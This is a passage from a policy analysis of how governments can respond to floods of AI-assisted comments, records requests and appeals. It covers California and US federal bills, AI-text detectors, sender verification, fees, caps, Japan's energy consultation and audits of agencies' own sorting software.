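The new section 8319 comes closer to addressing misattributed comments. It forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person appeared before a governmental agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. But the ban covers only false representations made with AI. A contractor who copies a stranger's name from a list and pastes it under a form letter does not break it. Someone who automates the copying with a simple script probably doesn't either, because the law defines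 AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

Section 8319 also sets no penalty. Prosecutors might be able to use California's unfair competition law, which allows them to seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act. A firm that filed 1,000 false comments could then face up to $2.5 million in penalties. This use of the law is untested and would work only against businesses. California's older ban on deceptive bots covers only sales and elections, so it would not apply to these comments.

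### The cities' case and the objections

The League of California Cities, the California State Association of Counties and several similar groups supported the bill. They argued that language models make it easier for "bad actors to misrepresent public opinion", and that automated submissions crowd out residents and use up staff time. Small local bodies have good reason to worry about staff time, because the Public Records Act generally gives a city clerk ten days to decide whether the city holds records it must release, however many requests arrive.

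They overstated their main evidence, the campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules. They wrote that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the emails. The air district heard from only three such people, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails.

Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and open government, opposed the bill. Both objected that it gave officials no criteria for deciding whether a submission came from a human. They argued that officials would have to question people about themselves to decide accurately, and that this would discourage some people. Oakland Privacy pointed out that the Brown Act lets people comment at local meetings under an alias or without giving a name. The First Amendment Coalition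 feared that an agency could declare a requester to be an AI and ignore the request.

That fear is reasonable, because ministers in New Zealand and Australia have blamed bots for submissions that came largely from real people. The enacted law has no criteria and no procedure for challenging an agency's decision. A records requester can still sue under California's existing law and recover legal fees after winning. If a council ignores a resident's comment as machine-written, the resident has a much weaker remedy, since the council usually doesn't have to respond to each commenter.

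The two groups also called the bill unnecessary, because agencies can already ask people to narrow requests that are too broad or burdensome. The First Amendment Coalition added that reporters and researchers may want AI to help them request the same records from many agencies. The argument about narrowing is strong for records requests but weaker for comments, because an agency can't deal with 20,000 letters under doubtful names by asking the senders to narrow them.

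### The tool that SB 1159 relies on

SB 1159 allows agencies to use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. The term comes from the California AI Transparency Act, which another law, SB 1000, amended on the same day. Companies that make generative AI systems must, where technically feasible, put a hidden marking in the systems' output. They must also offer people a free tool to check for it.

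Both duties cover only "image, video, or audio content", according to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026). Almost all the submissions that worry Californian agencies are text, which neither duty covers. The omission can't be an oversight about what AI produces, because the same act defines generative AI as including systems that write text. Text is also harder to mark. A company can attach hidden data to an image file, but such data doesn't carry over when a person copies a chatbot's words into an email. A company can instead hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words, but rewording the text weakens the pattern.

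The tools may help with fake video. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, worried about people using AI to impersonate participants on Zoom. But each company's tool only has to recognise content from that company's own system, so a clerk might need to try several. The tools also work on an uploaded file or a link, so someone would have to record a live speaker first. A video with no marking could still be fake, because the faker may have used a system whose maker ignores the law.

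SB 1159 does not stop an agency from buying a commercial AI-text detector, but it gives no guidance on choosing one or acting on the result. The bill would therefore have made little difference to the campaign that helped inspire it. The emails carried human names, the company that sent them is a "person", and its chief executive denies that it used AI to write them, which the verification tool could not have checked.

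### The federal bill and its predecessor

The idea behind H.R. 9643 once had support from both parties. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version, H.R. 7528, by voice vote in May 2024 (LegiPlex, 2024). That bill would have let agencies publish one example of a mass comment together with the number received. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, supported this in the debate, saying the count would ensure that "the volume of public sentiment is still fairly and effectively registered" (Congressional Record, 2024). Raskin gave the number of comments more weight than EPA does when it tells commenters that the process is not a vote.

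A Senate committee then removed the whole House text, including the duty to verify that commenters are human. Its replacement, in the U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), would have required the White House budget office to publish annual reports on mass, computer-generated and "falsely attributed" comments. The full Senate never passed the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended. The Senate committee's approach was better because it treated false attribution as a separate problem and would have measured each problem before telling agencies how to solve it.

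In July 2026 Clay Higgins, the Louisiana Republican behind the 2024 bill, introduced H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). It returns to the House text, including the verification duty and the option to publish a single example. James Comer, the Oversight Committee's chairman, then offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which drops that option. On 22 July the committee approved an amended bill, presumably Comer's version, by 24 votes to 19.

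Only Republicans voted for the bill and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that he had changed the bill to address the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The statement doesn't explain why the Democrats still opposed it. LegiScan's August listing, *Bill Texts* (2026), shows no action after the committee vote. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

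Comer's version sets these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 240 days | The White House budget office issues guidance on verifying that commenters are human and identifying mass comments |
| 1 year | Each agency adopts a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments |
| 18 months | Agencies update their websites |
| 2 years | GAO recommends how to identify computer-generated comments |

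Oddly, agencies would have to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments up to a year before GAO advised them on how to recognise one. The bill defines such a comment as one whose "substance" comes primarily from software, which is sensible in principle but hard to apply. A farmer who tells a chatbot which tractors the new equipment doesn't fit has supplied the substance, even if the chatbot wrote every sentence. But the official sees only the finished letter and can't tell how much the farmer contributed.

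Under the bill, an agency must check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being is submitting a comment, but not that a human wrote it. Higgins justified the bill partly by describing false profiles, such as one man who sends the same comment from many email accounts. That man would pass the check because he is human. Regulations.gov already has a CAPTCHA, and an agency could argue that this satisfies the duty for comments made there. Email has no such test, so the bill might lead agencies to stop accepting comments by email.

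The bill also leaves open what happens to a comment that fails the check. It states that nothing in it affects how agencies consider mass comments, but it has no similar provision for computer-generated comments. An agency might conclude that it can ignore them, but doing so would be risky because the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to consider relevant material.

### Authorship, existence and consent

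Enforcing either measure means answering up to three different questions about a submission. Did a machine write the text? Does the named person exist? Did that person agree to the submission? These examples show how little one answer reveals about the others:

| Submission | Machine-written? | Named person exists? | Person agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An appeal that a disabled man drafts with a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
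| A form letter that a contractor files under a stranger's name | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's letter under an invented name | Yes | No | No |
| A tenant's own letter under an alias | No | No | Yes, under another name |

Most people would object to both the contractor's letter and the chatbot's letter under an invented name. A rule against machine-written text would block the chatbot's letter but not the contractor's, and it would also block the disabled man's appeal. A rule requiring every name to belong to a real person would allow the contractor's letter but block the tenant's, even though the Brown Act allows aliases at local meetings.

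Consent is the hardest to check, because the letter contains no evidence of it. Someone has to ask the named person, or have them confirm the submission when it arrives. Consent can also be partial. A supporter may click "send a message for me" without seeing the wording, and later say they didn't write the letter even though they agree with it. An agency that asks only "did you write this?" would count that supporter as a victim of forgery. It would learn more by asking separately whether the person authorised the message and whether they agree with it.

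### How accurate AI-text detectors are

The best commercial detectors are now much more accurate than their reputation suggests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of several kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors all did better than the open-source one, and the best of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human. This held even for very short passages and for text that had gone through a "humanizer", software meant to disguise AI writing. The claim that detectors don't work is therefore an outdated reason for an agency to reject them.

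The choice of detector and threshold matters a great deal, however. A strict threshold, like the 99% score that Shin and colleagues required for consumer complaints, wrongly flags fewer people who write for themselves but misses more AI text. It suits researchers, who can tolerate missed cases, better than an office that wants to find every AI-written letter.

Edited text is a harder problem because the right answer is often unclear. For *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi had language models polish human writing, from light corrections to heavy rewriting. Detectors frequently flagged text that the models had barely changed, and they were poor at distinguishing light editing from heavy. H.R. 9643 would require agencies to have a policy that depends on this distinction, between software that supplied the substance of a comment and software that tidied it up.

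Detectors can also make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. Weixin Liang, who later led the study that measured AI writing in American complaints, tested seven detectors with colleagues in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the share wrongly flagged fell to about 12%.

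Those detectors are now old, and better ones probably make far fewer such mistakes. But even if the average error rate is low, the rate could still be high among immigrants appealing against benefit decisions, who may be a small part of a vendor's test data. A public body can check this easily by running a detector on letters it received before ChatGPT existed. Almost every flag would be a false positive, and staff could compare the rate for people who had asked for an interpreter with the rate for everyone else. To measure how much AI text the detector misses, staff would need new examples, which they could generate with several current chatbots.

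### A detector and 20,000 comments

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, of which 5,000 are machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Written by people | 300 | 14,700 | 15,000 |

The detector is quite good as a test of authorship here, since about 94% of the 4,800 comments it flags are machine-written. But if only 200 of the 20,000 comments were machine-written, it would flag 180 of them along with 396 human-written comments, so most of its flags would be wrong. An agency therefore can't tell how far to trust a flag unless it knows how common AI text is.

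None of these figures shows whether the named people consented. Suppose they never agreed to 1,000 of the machine-written comments and 2,000 of the others, and that within each group, consent makes no difference to how often the detector flags a comment. If the agency rejects every flagged comment, it removes 940 misattributed comments but also rejects 3,860 from people who meant to send them, about four for each misattributed one. The other 2,060 misattributed comments stay in the docket.

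A perfect detector would do no better, because it would identify machine-written comments when the agency needs to find those submitted without the named person's consent. It would flag exactly the 5,000 machine-written comments, of which 4,000 came from people who agreed to them, and miss all 2,000 misattributed comments that humans had written.

A detector's result may still be useful as a clue. If 3,000 comments that look machine-written arrive within an hour from one company's server, staff have good reason to contact a random sample of the people named on them. They should then judge the batch by the replies.

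### Checking the sender

An agency can instead check the sender when a submission arrives, without analysing its style. Four methods are available or in development, and they establish quite different things:

| Check | What it establishes | Whom it may exclude | Effect on anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | Someone who controls the address approved the submission | People without email, or who miss the message | The agency learns an address, which need not show a name |
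| CAPTCHA | Weak evidence that a person was present | Some people with visual or cognitive disabilities | Small |
| Digital identity | Someone logged in to the account of a real, named person | People without documents or a suitable phone | The agency usually learns the name |
| Proof of personhood | The holder of a one-per-person credential took part | People who can't or won't get the credential | Small, if the design works |

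The simplest way for an agency to ask about consent is to email the full comment to the address submitted with it and ask the person to approve it. This works well when a contractor has used a real person's name with that person's real email address. It fails if the contractor supplies an address of its own, because the contractor can then approve the comment. Agencies can look for signs of this, such as hundreds of new addresses at one obscure domain, but a careful contractor would avoid leaving them.

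Few of the people whom Southern California's air district contacted replied, but an email that arrives a minute after someone submits a comment should get a much better response. Some genuine senders will miss it in a spam folder, so a missing reply shouldn't count as proof of forgery. The email could include a second link for people who did not send the comment. If 200 people used that link, the agency would have evidence within days that comments were filed under the wrong names.

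CAPTCHAs are cheap to install, but they are now weak evidence that a sender is human. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that their software solved every image puzzle they gave it in a widely used system. Commercial services also pay people to solve such puzzles for a few dollars per thousand. At $3 per thousand, a campaign could get past 20,000 CAPTCHAs for $60. A CAPTCHA still stops careless automation, which may justify using one on a busy form. But it cannot show that a sender's name is real, as Washington State found.

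Tests that check whether a submitter is human can shut out people with disabilities. A blind person can't solve an image puzzle, and the audio version may be hard to understand, or useless to someone who is also deaf. A test designed to block software may also block an AI assistant that a disabled person uses to fill in forms. California's law protects that kind of assistance, so an agency there should offer another way to submit.

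Digital identity gives the best evidence that a named person exists. After a one-time check against official documents, the sender logs in through a government account or a wallet app. A contractor with a stolen list of names would also have to get into each person's account to file under those names. The login is also fairly good evidence of consent, though a relative or an adviser may have the password.

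It also excludes the most people. Someone without a passport or driving licence may fail the document check, and someone without a suitable phone may be unable to complete it. Undocumented immigrants who have identity documents may still be afraid to give their details to a government. Foreigners can file US federal records requests but may not qualify for an American government account. A tenant who reports a dangerous building may fear that officials will give their name to the landlord, even if the officials promise not to publish it.

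Identity checks add the least burden in benefit appeals, where the office has to know who the claimant is anyway. They are much harder to justify for comments on rules. An anonymous engineer who finds an error in an agency's cost estimate has helped the agency, and knowing the engineer's name would add little if staff can check the arithmetic.

Proofs of personhood are meant to stop duplicate submissions without revealing names. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, describes them. Suppose a woman visits a government office once with her passport. The office checks that she hasn't already received a credential and issues one, which her phone stores as a secret key. When she comments on a rule, the phone combines the key with the docket number to produce a code. It also produces a mathematical proof that the code comes from a valid credential, without revealing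 whose.

If she comments again on the same rule, the phone produces the same code, so the agency can see that one person has commented twice. The code is different for each rule, so the agency can't link her comments across rules. Requiring a separate credential for each name would prevent one student from filing millions of comments under invented names, as happened in the net neutrality docket.

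The credential would not show who wrote the comment, and it would show whether the sender lives in the area only if the issuer added proof of residence. People could also lend or sell their credentials. At $10 each, 20,000 credentials would cost a campaign $200,000. That is far more than the $60 for CAPTCHAs, but an industry with billions at stake could afford it. People who distrust the government may not want a credential from it, and World, a private project that issues one after scanning people's eyes, will put off others. No public body appears to require such a credential for comments yet.

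The right check depends on how officials will use the submission. A federal agency that has to answer arguments can accept a comment without knowing who sent it, and should try to avoid checks that keep useful objections out. An elected board that wants to cite the number of residents against a rule needs evidence that each of them exists, lives there and agreed to the submission. The board could read every comment for its arguments but count only confirmed residents. The tenant with an alias would then still be heard, and a contractor would gain much less by submitting comments under a list of names.

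## Fees, caps and redesigned procedures

Checking who sent each letter doesn't help an office that has too many genuine letters to read. The office can limit what people send or increase what it can handle. Limits can take effect within weeks, but they also turn away people with good cases, and most don't restrict how long each letter is.

### Fees and journeys

From 2013, people in Great Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to take an employer to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The government had hoped to deter weak claims, but the share of claims that succeeded also fell, as the Supreme Court noted when it struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017).

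A fee most deters people who have little money or little to gain, largely regardless of whether they are right. A worker who was clearly owed £300 in unpaid wages faced fees of £390. The tribunal could order the employer to refund the fees, but the worker had to pay them first.

Senders with more at stake will often pay the fee. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, already charges about A$90 for a dismissal claim, with waivers for hardship. Even so, RadicalxChange cites a 40% jump in the Commission's cases, and the Commission thinks generative AI contributed to it. A dismissal claim can be worth months of pay, so A$90 is a minor factor in deciding whether to file. The fee that Australia's government proposed for records requests would likewise have done little to deter a rich or hostile requester.

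Schmitz and colleagues point out that charging for welfare applications is also illegal in many countries. A government can instead reduce what intermediaries earn without changing the individual's right to object, as the Dutch did with property valuations.

Requiring people to appear in person stops automated submissions almost completely, because software can't attend an appointment. It also stops some disabled people, carers, shift workers and people who live far from the office. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people claim disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The people who gave up were therefore more likely than the average applicant to have qualified. An in-person requirement is a different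 policy from an office closure, but it also adds a journey.

In both cases, the barrier reduced the number of claims without improving their quality. This is fairly strong evidence against the common argument that a small barrier removes mainly frivolous claims.

### Six applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, capped grant applications partly because of AI. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled some principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, the agency has accepted no more than six applications a year from each investigator, excluding those for training and conference grants. Revised versions of rejected applications count towards the limit, as do applications led by several investigators.

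According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. The cap of six therefore probably does little to reduce the ordinary workload. It mainly protects against a few people sending far more than everyone else. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply, and 130 of them send eight applications each while the rest send two. The cap removes 260 applications, or about 1% of the total. But if AI leads those 130 to send 40 each, the cap removes 4,420, or 18%.

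The same policy bars applications "substantially developed by AI", a ban that is much harder to enforce than the cap. NIH says it uses detection software, and it can suspend or end a grant if it discovers AI writing later. But a scientist who had a chatbot rewrite two pages can't easily tell whether that counts as substantial. The cap avoids this problem because NIH only has to count each investigator's applications. The count is reliable because investigators apply through accounts in their own names.

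The cap most hurts scientists with many good projects, particularly when money is scarce. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the funding rate for established investigators fell from 27% to 20% in a year. Scientists who face worse odds have reason to apply more often. If each application had an independent 15% chance, six would give a scientist a 62% chance of at least one grant, and nine would give 77%. A laboratory could get around the limit by naming a different colleague as leader, though the application would count toward that colleague's own limit of six.

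NIH has kept the policy. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, lists a counting period that runs to May 2027.

A yearly cap suits grants because few scientists have more than six good proposals in a year. It would work poorly for records requests, since an investigative reporter may need to file 20 for one story. A cap also works only if the office can tell senders apart, and many consultations accept anonymous comments.

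### Japan's energy consultation

Japan received 41,421 public comments in the winter of 2024–25 on its national energy plan, which supported greater use of nuclear power. Forty-six people sent 3,940 of them, and one person sent 457, according to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (nishio, 2025), a blogger's translation of a newspaper report. The economy ministry believed these people had used AI. Officials had seen people on social media sharing AI-written drafts and working in shifts. But some of the repeated comments were one-line slogans against nuclear power, which anyone can copy and paste without AI.

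Even if the ministry had limited those 46 people to ten comments each, it would have removed only 3,480 comments and still had almost 38,000.

Schmitz and colleagues write that the authorities blocked some submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but it is unclear how far this went. In *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題*, a Japanese law article on mass comments, Masaki (2025) cites press reports that senior officials discussed the option of refusing repeated texts from the same IP address, but he doesn't say that the government adopted it. The two accounts could both be right if officials blocked a few addresses during the consultation and considered a general rule afterwards.

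Address blocking can shut out everyone in a student residence or office that shares one address, while a determined sender can switch to another in seconds. It can also block people who are following the portal's rules. Kiko Network (2025), a climate group, tells supporters that they are officially asked to submit one opinion per form and may send several forms without giving a name. Someone with five points would therefore submit five forms from one address. Refusing only repeated texts would spare that person, but a chatbot can reword a text as often as its user likes.

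The government's confirmed response was milder. Masaki reports that some people had been competing for round receipt numbers, such as 10,000. The internal affairs ministry therefore replaced consecutive numbers with random ones, which ended the competition without excluding anybody. It also told ministries that they could publish rounded totals.

A few months earlier, in August 2024, the government had made automated commenting easier by removing the image test people had to pass before commenting on e-Gov, its online portal. Restoring the test would at least slow down scripts.

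In *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025), the anti-nuclear group CNIC opposes the proposed restrictions. It argues that an AI-written comment still represents the view of the person who gave the instructions, and that large numbers of comments show public interest. This is right about a person who sends one comment, but 457 comments from the same sender don't measure public interest. CNIC's better argument is that officials have usually settled a draft plan with industry and local governments by the time the public sees it, so people who feel ignored try to make an impression with numbers.

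### Length limits and batches

Japan's comment portal limits each submission to 6,000 characters. CNIC says this can force people to split their opinion into several submissions, because consultation documents may run to hundreds of pages. A length limit therefore tends to increase the number of submissions, and a cap on the number encourages longer ones. An office that wants to limit the total amount of text has to use both. For example, allowing each person six submissions of up to three pages would limit them to 18 pages.

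Long submissions were a nuisance even before chatbots. Masaki describes a 2019 US Senate staff report, which found that people had filed the full texts of *War and Peace* and *Les Misérables* as comments on net neutrality. A length limit would have blocked both filings without keeping out anyone who had something relevant to say. Length limits are riskier in benefit appeals, where a complicated illness may take many pages to document. Limiting the argument to a few pages while allowing unlimited medical evidence would protect most of these claimants.

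An authority can also deal with many submissions at once. Schmitz and colleagues report, with few details, that authorities dismissed responses in batches in Japan's energy consultation and in German consultations on the environmental effects of projects. German procedural law lets an authority treat more than 50 people who send identical texts as a group with one representative. People who have a chatbot reword the text may fall outside that rule.

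Grouping can save a lot of work. CNIC cites a newspaper report that another Japanese consultation, on reusing soil removed after the Fukushima nuclear accident, drew 207,000 comments, 96% of which had matching wording. At three minutes per comment, one person would need about six years to read them all, but around ten weeks to read the other 4%, or about 8,300 comments.

Officials still have to check each copy for additions before dismissing the batch. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies publishing only one example of a mass comment also explain how they grouped the copies and report the total. Masaki thinks Japan is doing the opposite by rounding its totals. In his view, officials don't have to follow the majority of comments, but an accurate count makes it harder for them to pretend they received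 no objections.

| Limit | Effect on many submissions | Effect on long ones | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Strong, except on well-funded senders | None | People with little money or small claims |
| Appearing in person | Strong | Little | Disabled people, carers, rural residents |
| Cap per person | Strong if the office can identify senders | None, and may make them longer | People with many genuine requests |
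| Length limit | None, and may make them more numerous | Strong | People with complicated cases |
| Address blocking | Weak | None | People who share a connection |
| Grouping | Strong for copies, weaker for rewordings | Little | Anyone whose added point goes unread |

### Forms that ask for facts

A well-designed form can shorten submissions without turning anyone away. A benefits office could ask which decision the person disputes, which fact is wrong and which document shows it, then leave a 300-word box for anything else. People could still use a chatbot to answer, but it would have little room to invent case law. California's small claims courts seem to have avoided a surge because they use a one-page form, which suggests that this approach can work.

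Asking for finished text can create more work for the office that receives it, as the US House of Representatives shows. Its Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into bills. Requests to the office rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress, according to RadicalxChange, and the office's lawyers report that cleaning up AI-drafted text from members' staff takes longer than drafting a bill from scratch. A short description of the change a member wants would be more useful to the lawyers than a 30-page draft.

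People may not report a problem that fits none of a form's boxes, so the free-text box matters. A form that is easy for people to complete is also easy for an AI agent, so forms shorten submissions more than they reduce their number. But ordinary software can process standard answers, and each additional form takes less staff time than an additional letter.

A government that already holds the information can fill in the form itself. Bettinger, Long and colleagues tested this with American student aid in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (2012). Tax preparers used families' tax returns to complete most of the aid application on the spot. Of the high school seniors whose families received this help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of the others. Information about aid alone produced no such improvement.

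Pre-filling can remove the application almost entirely. In Estonia, when a birth is registered, the social insurance board offers the parents family benefits, and they only have to confirm. TNO favours this approach because people who receive a benefit automatically don't have to apply for it. They also don't need a chatbot to explain the rules.

The main cost is paying more people. That is the purpose of a benefit, but a finance ministry that budgeted for 60% of eligible people to claim will have to find more money. Pre-filling also requires departments to share personal data, so a mistake in one register can affect thousands of payments. Schmitz and colleagues note that linking such systems can take years and often requires new laws.

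### Removing reasons to write

People make some submissions only because an office has withheld something or made a mistake. US agencies must publish online any record they have released that people have requested at least three times. This saves both sides work when many people want the same contract or inspection report. It can't help an immigrant who needs her own file, and such requests make up a large share of the total. A secure website where people can download their own records would help them more. Publishing also takes staff time, because private details have to be removed from documents that perhaps nobody else will read.

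Better first decisions would prevent many appeals. At German job centres, about half of successful objections, or roughly 13% to 17% of all objections, succeed because of the office's own errors or omissions. An office that records why each objection succeeded can address the most common error first.

Some backlogs mostly need more staff. At the rate and cost of American records offices in fiscal 2025, clearing the federal backlog would take about 1,000 people working for a year, on top of the staff handling new requests, and cost around $126 million. Hiring is expensive but predictable, and it works whether or not AI caused the backlog. However, recruitment and training take months, so hiring is a poor response to a sudden surge.

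### Lotteries for grants

When many good applicants compete for a few grants, assessors spend much of their time ranking proposals that are almost equally good. Since 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small research grants, worth up to £10,000. Assessors decide which applications meet the quality standard, and the Academy then picks the winners from those at random.

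The Academy introduced the draw to make the awards fairer, and it said early results showed a more diverse group of winners. The draw also limits what applicants can gain by polishing their text with AI, because better prose doesn't improve a proposal's chances once it is good enough to enter. Assessors can stop reading once they are sure a proposal meets the standard.

But a lottery rewards people who enter many times. Suppose 300 proposals meet the standard and the funder can pay for 100. A scientist with one of those proposals has a one-in-three chance of winning, while a scientist with four has about an 80% chance of winning at least once. A lottery therefore needs a cap like NIH's, or AI will shift the competition from writing polished proposals to submitting more of them. A lottery also suits only things that nobody has a right to, so a court can't use one to decide whose appeal it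 will read.

### Measuring opinion without counting letters

An elected board that wants to know what residents think can survey a random sample of them. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer and 62% oppose a rule, the true share among all residents is probably within about three percentage points of that. Twenty thousand letters don't allow a similar estimate, because the writers chose themselves or a campaign recruited them. A campaign can use a chatbot to produce more letters, but not to add people to the pollster's sample. Many people ignore surveys, though, and those who answer may differ from those who don't, so the real uncertainty is larger than three points.

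A poll mostly records first impressions, which may be poor guidance on a technical rule. A citizens' panel gives a smaller group time to learn. Organisers invite people at random, select a group that resembles the population, and have the members hear experts and campaigners before they vote. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66% of referendum voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, so the match is only rough evidence that the panel reflected the country.

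Panels are slow and expensive, and a panel of 99 people has a wide margin of error. They make sense for a national energy plan but are hard to justify for a go-kart track. They also can't replace written comments, because the engineer who knows why a rule won't work is unlikely to be on the panel. Submissions can supply the arguments, and a panel or poll can measure how widely people share them.

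RadicalxChange proposes a cheaper method and wants five to ten volunteer offices in Congress to test it. The software looks for "bridging" positions that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In one common version, participants vote on short statements and the software groups those who vote alike. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. Statement A has the support of 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, while statement B has the support of 70% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller. In a simple count, A wins by 865 votes to 695. A bridging score multiplies the two groups' support rates, giving A about 0.10 and B about 0.46, so B ranks higher.

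Ten thousand more copies of one letter would add little to such a score. RadicalxChange acknowledges that a campaign could still cheat by inventing people with different opinions, and relies on checking where messages come from to catch this. The weakness is more serious than RadicalxChange suggests, because language models are good at writing in many voices. Bridging also favours agreement, so it could give a low rank to an unpopular but legally decisive objection. An office could use bridging to learn about opinion, but not to decide which comments need an answer.

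### Checking an agency's own software

Many agencies will use AI to sort submissions whatever other changes they make. They should first publish what the software does with each submission, what it can reject, who checks it and how often it is wrong. They can withhold the exact settings, because publishing them would help campaign contractors more than ordinary people. According to Masaki, a 2020 American report on AI in federal agencies warned that a company that screens comments for the government could also sell its clients advice on getting past the screen. Agencies could forbid this in their contracts.

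Someone should also read everything the software marks for rejection. If it marks 5% of 20,000 complaints, a person can read those 1,000 in about 50 hours at three minutes each. If it marks 60%, the reading takes 600 hours and most of the saving in staff time disappears. This rule gives the agency a reason to have the software mark few complaints for rejection and to use it mainly for grouping and routing.

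For submissions that the software only sets aside, perhaps as needing no further action, reading a random sample takes much less work. Suppose the software has set aside 50,000 submissions and an auditor picks 300 at random. If 1% of the 50,000 deserved attention, each pick has a 99% chance of being one that didn't, so the chance that the auditor finds none that did is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

| True share wrongly discarded | Chance of finding none in 300 |
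|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

An auditor who reads 300 submissions and finds no mistakes can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%, a figure estimated by dividing three by the sample size. One mistake would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 submissions and find no mistakes.

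A rate just under 1% could mean almost 500 wrongly discarded submissions out of 50,000. That may be tolerable for messages of support for a go-kart track, but not for complaints about dangerous buildings. The rate could also be much higher for a small group than it is overall. If 2% of the discarded submissions came from people who had used an interpreter, a sample of 300 would contain only about six such submissions. The auditor should take a separate sample from any group the software seems likely to misread. The readers shouldn't see the software's reason for discarding a submission, since it may influence them.

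This audit would not show whether software that summarises comments misses arguments. To find out, an official and the software can independently list the arguments in the same random set of letters. Suppose the official finds 40, the software finds 45, and 36 appear on both lists. The software found 36 of the official's 40, or 90%. If it also found 90% of the arguments the official missed, its 45 are 90% of the total, so the total is about 50. Together they found 49, so about one argument is on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

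The estimate is too optimistic if both tend to miss the same subtle points. But it allows for arguments that people overlook, unlike a comparison with staff's old notes.

The person who sent the submission also needs a way to challenge the result. For example, a notice could say that software classified a complaint as a noise dispute and give the person 30 days to ask an official to review it. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. It is unclear whether this right applies when software only puts a letter at the back of a queue. Masaki argues that the government violates a commenter's procedural rights if AI deletes or fails to publish a comment that no person has looked at.

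Agencies may worry that everyone will ask for a second look. They could limit the extra work by answering such requests with a short human check instead of a full appeal. Successful requests would also show where the software makes mistakes.

### Speed against fairness

The people who have to clear the queue tend to favour limits because they are quicker to introduce. A minister can close an email address this week, whereas linking registers so that people no longer need to apply may take a decade. Australian ministers wanted a fee for records requests, the Hesse social court and Saxony's justice minister have raised the idea of charging claimants, and NIH chose its cap. TNO and RadicalxChange would rather increase capacity, and CNIC wants the public involved earlier. Neither position is unreasonable, but these last three organisations don't have to explain delays to claimants.

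Schmitz and colleagues also prefer adding capacity, and they recommend that governments prepare so they have an alternative to limits when a surge comes. Governments should rank their services by how exposed they are, connect digital identity to the most exposed ones, and find out in advance which responses the law allows. The last step takes few resources and could matter a great deal. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that Parliament did not design any of Britain's existing limits on records requests with machine-written requests in mind.

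A government could use digital identity to fill in forms for people or to cap the number of submissions each person can make, and the second use is quicker to introduce.

An overwhelmed office may have to limit demand first and redesign the service later. Once the limit has shrunk the backlog, though, the redesign may never happen. Giving each limit an expiry date would help. Before renewing a limit, the office could publish how many people started an application without finishing it, and whether the share of successful claims had risen. If that share had fallen, as it did after Britain introduced tribunal fees, the office would have good reason to think the limit was keeping out people with valid claims.
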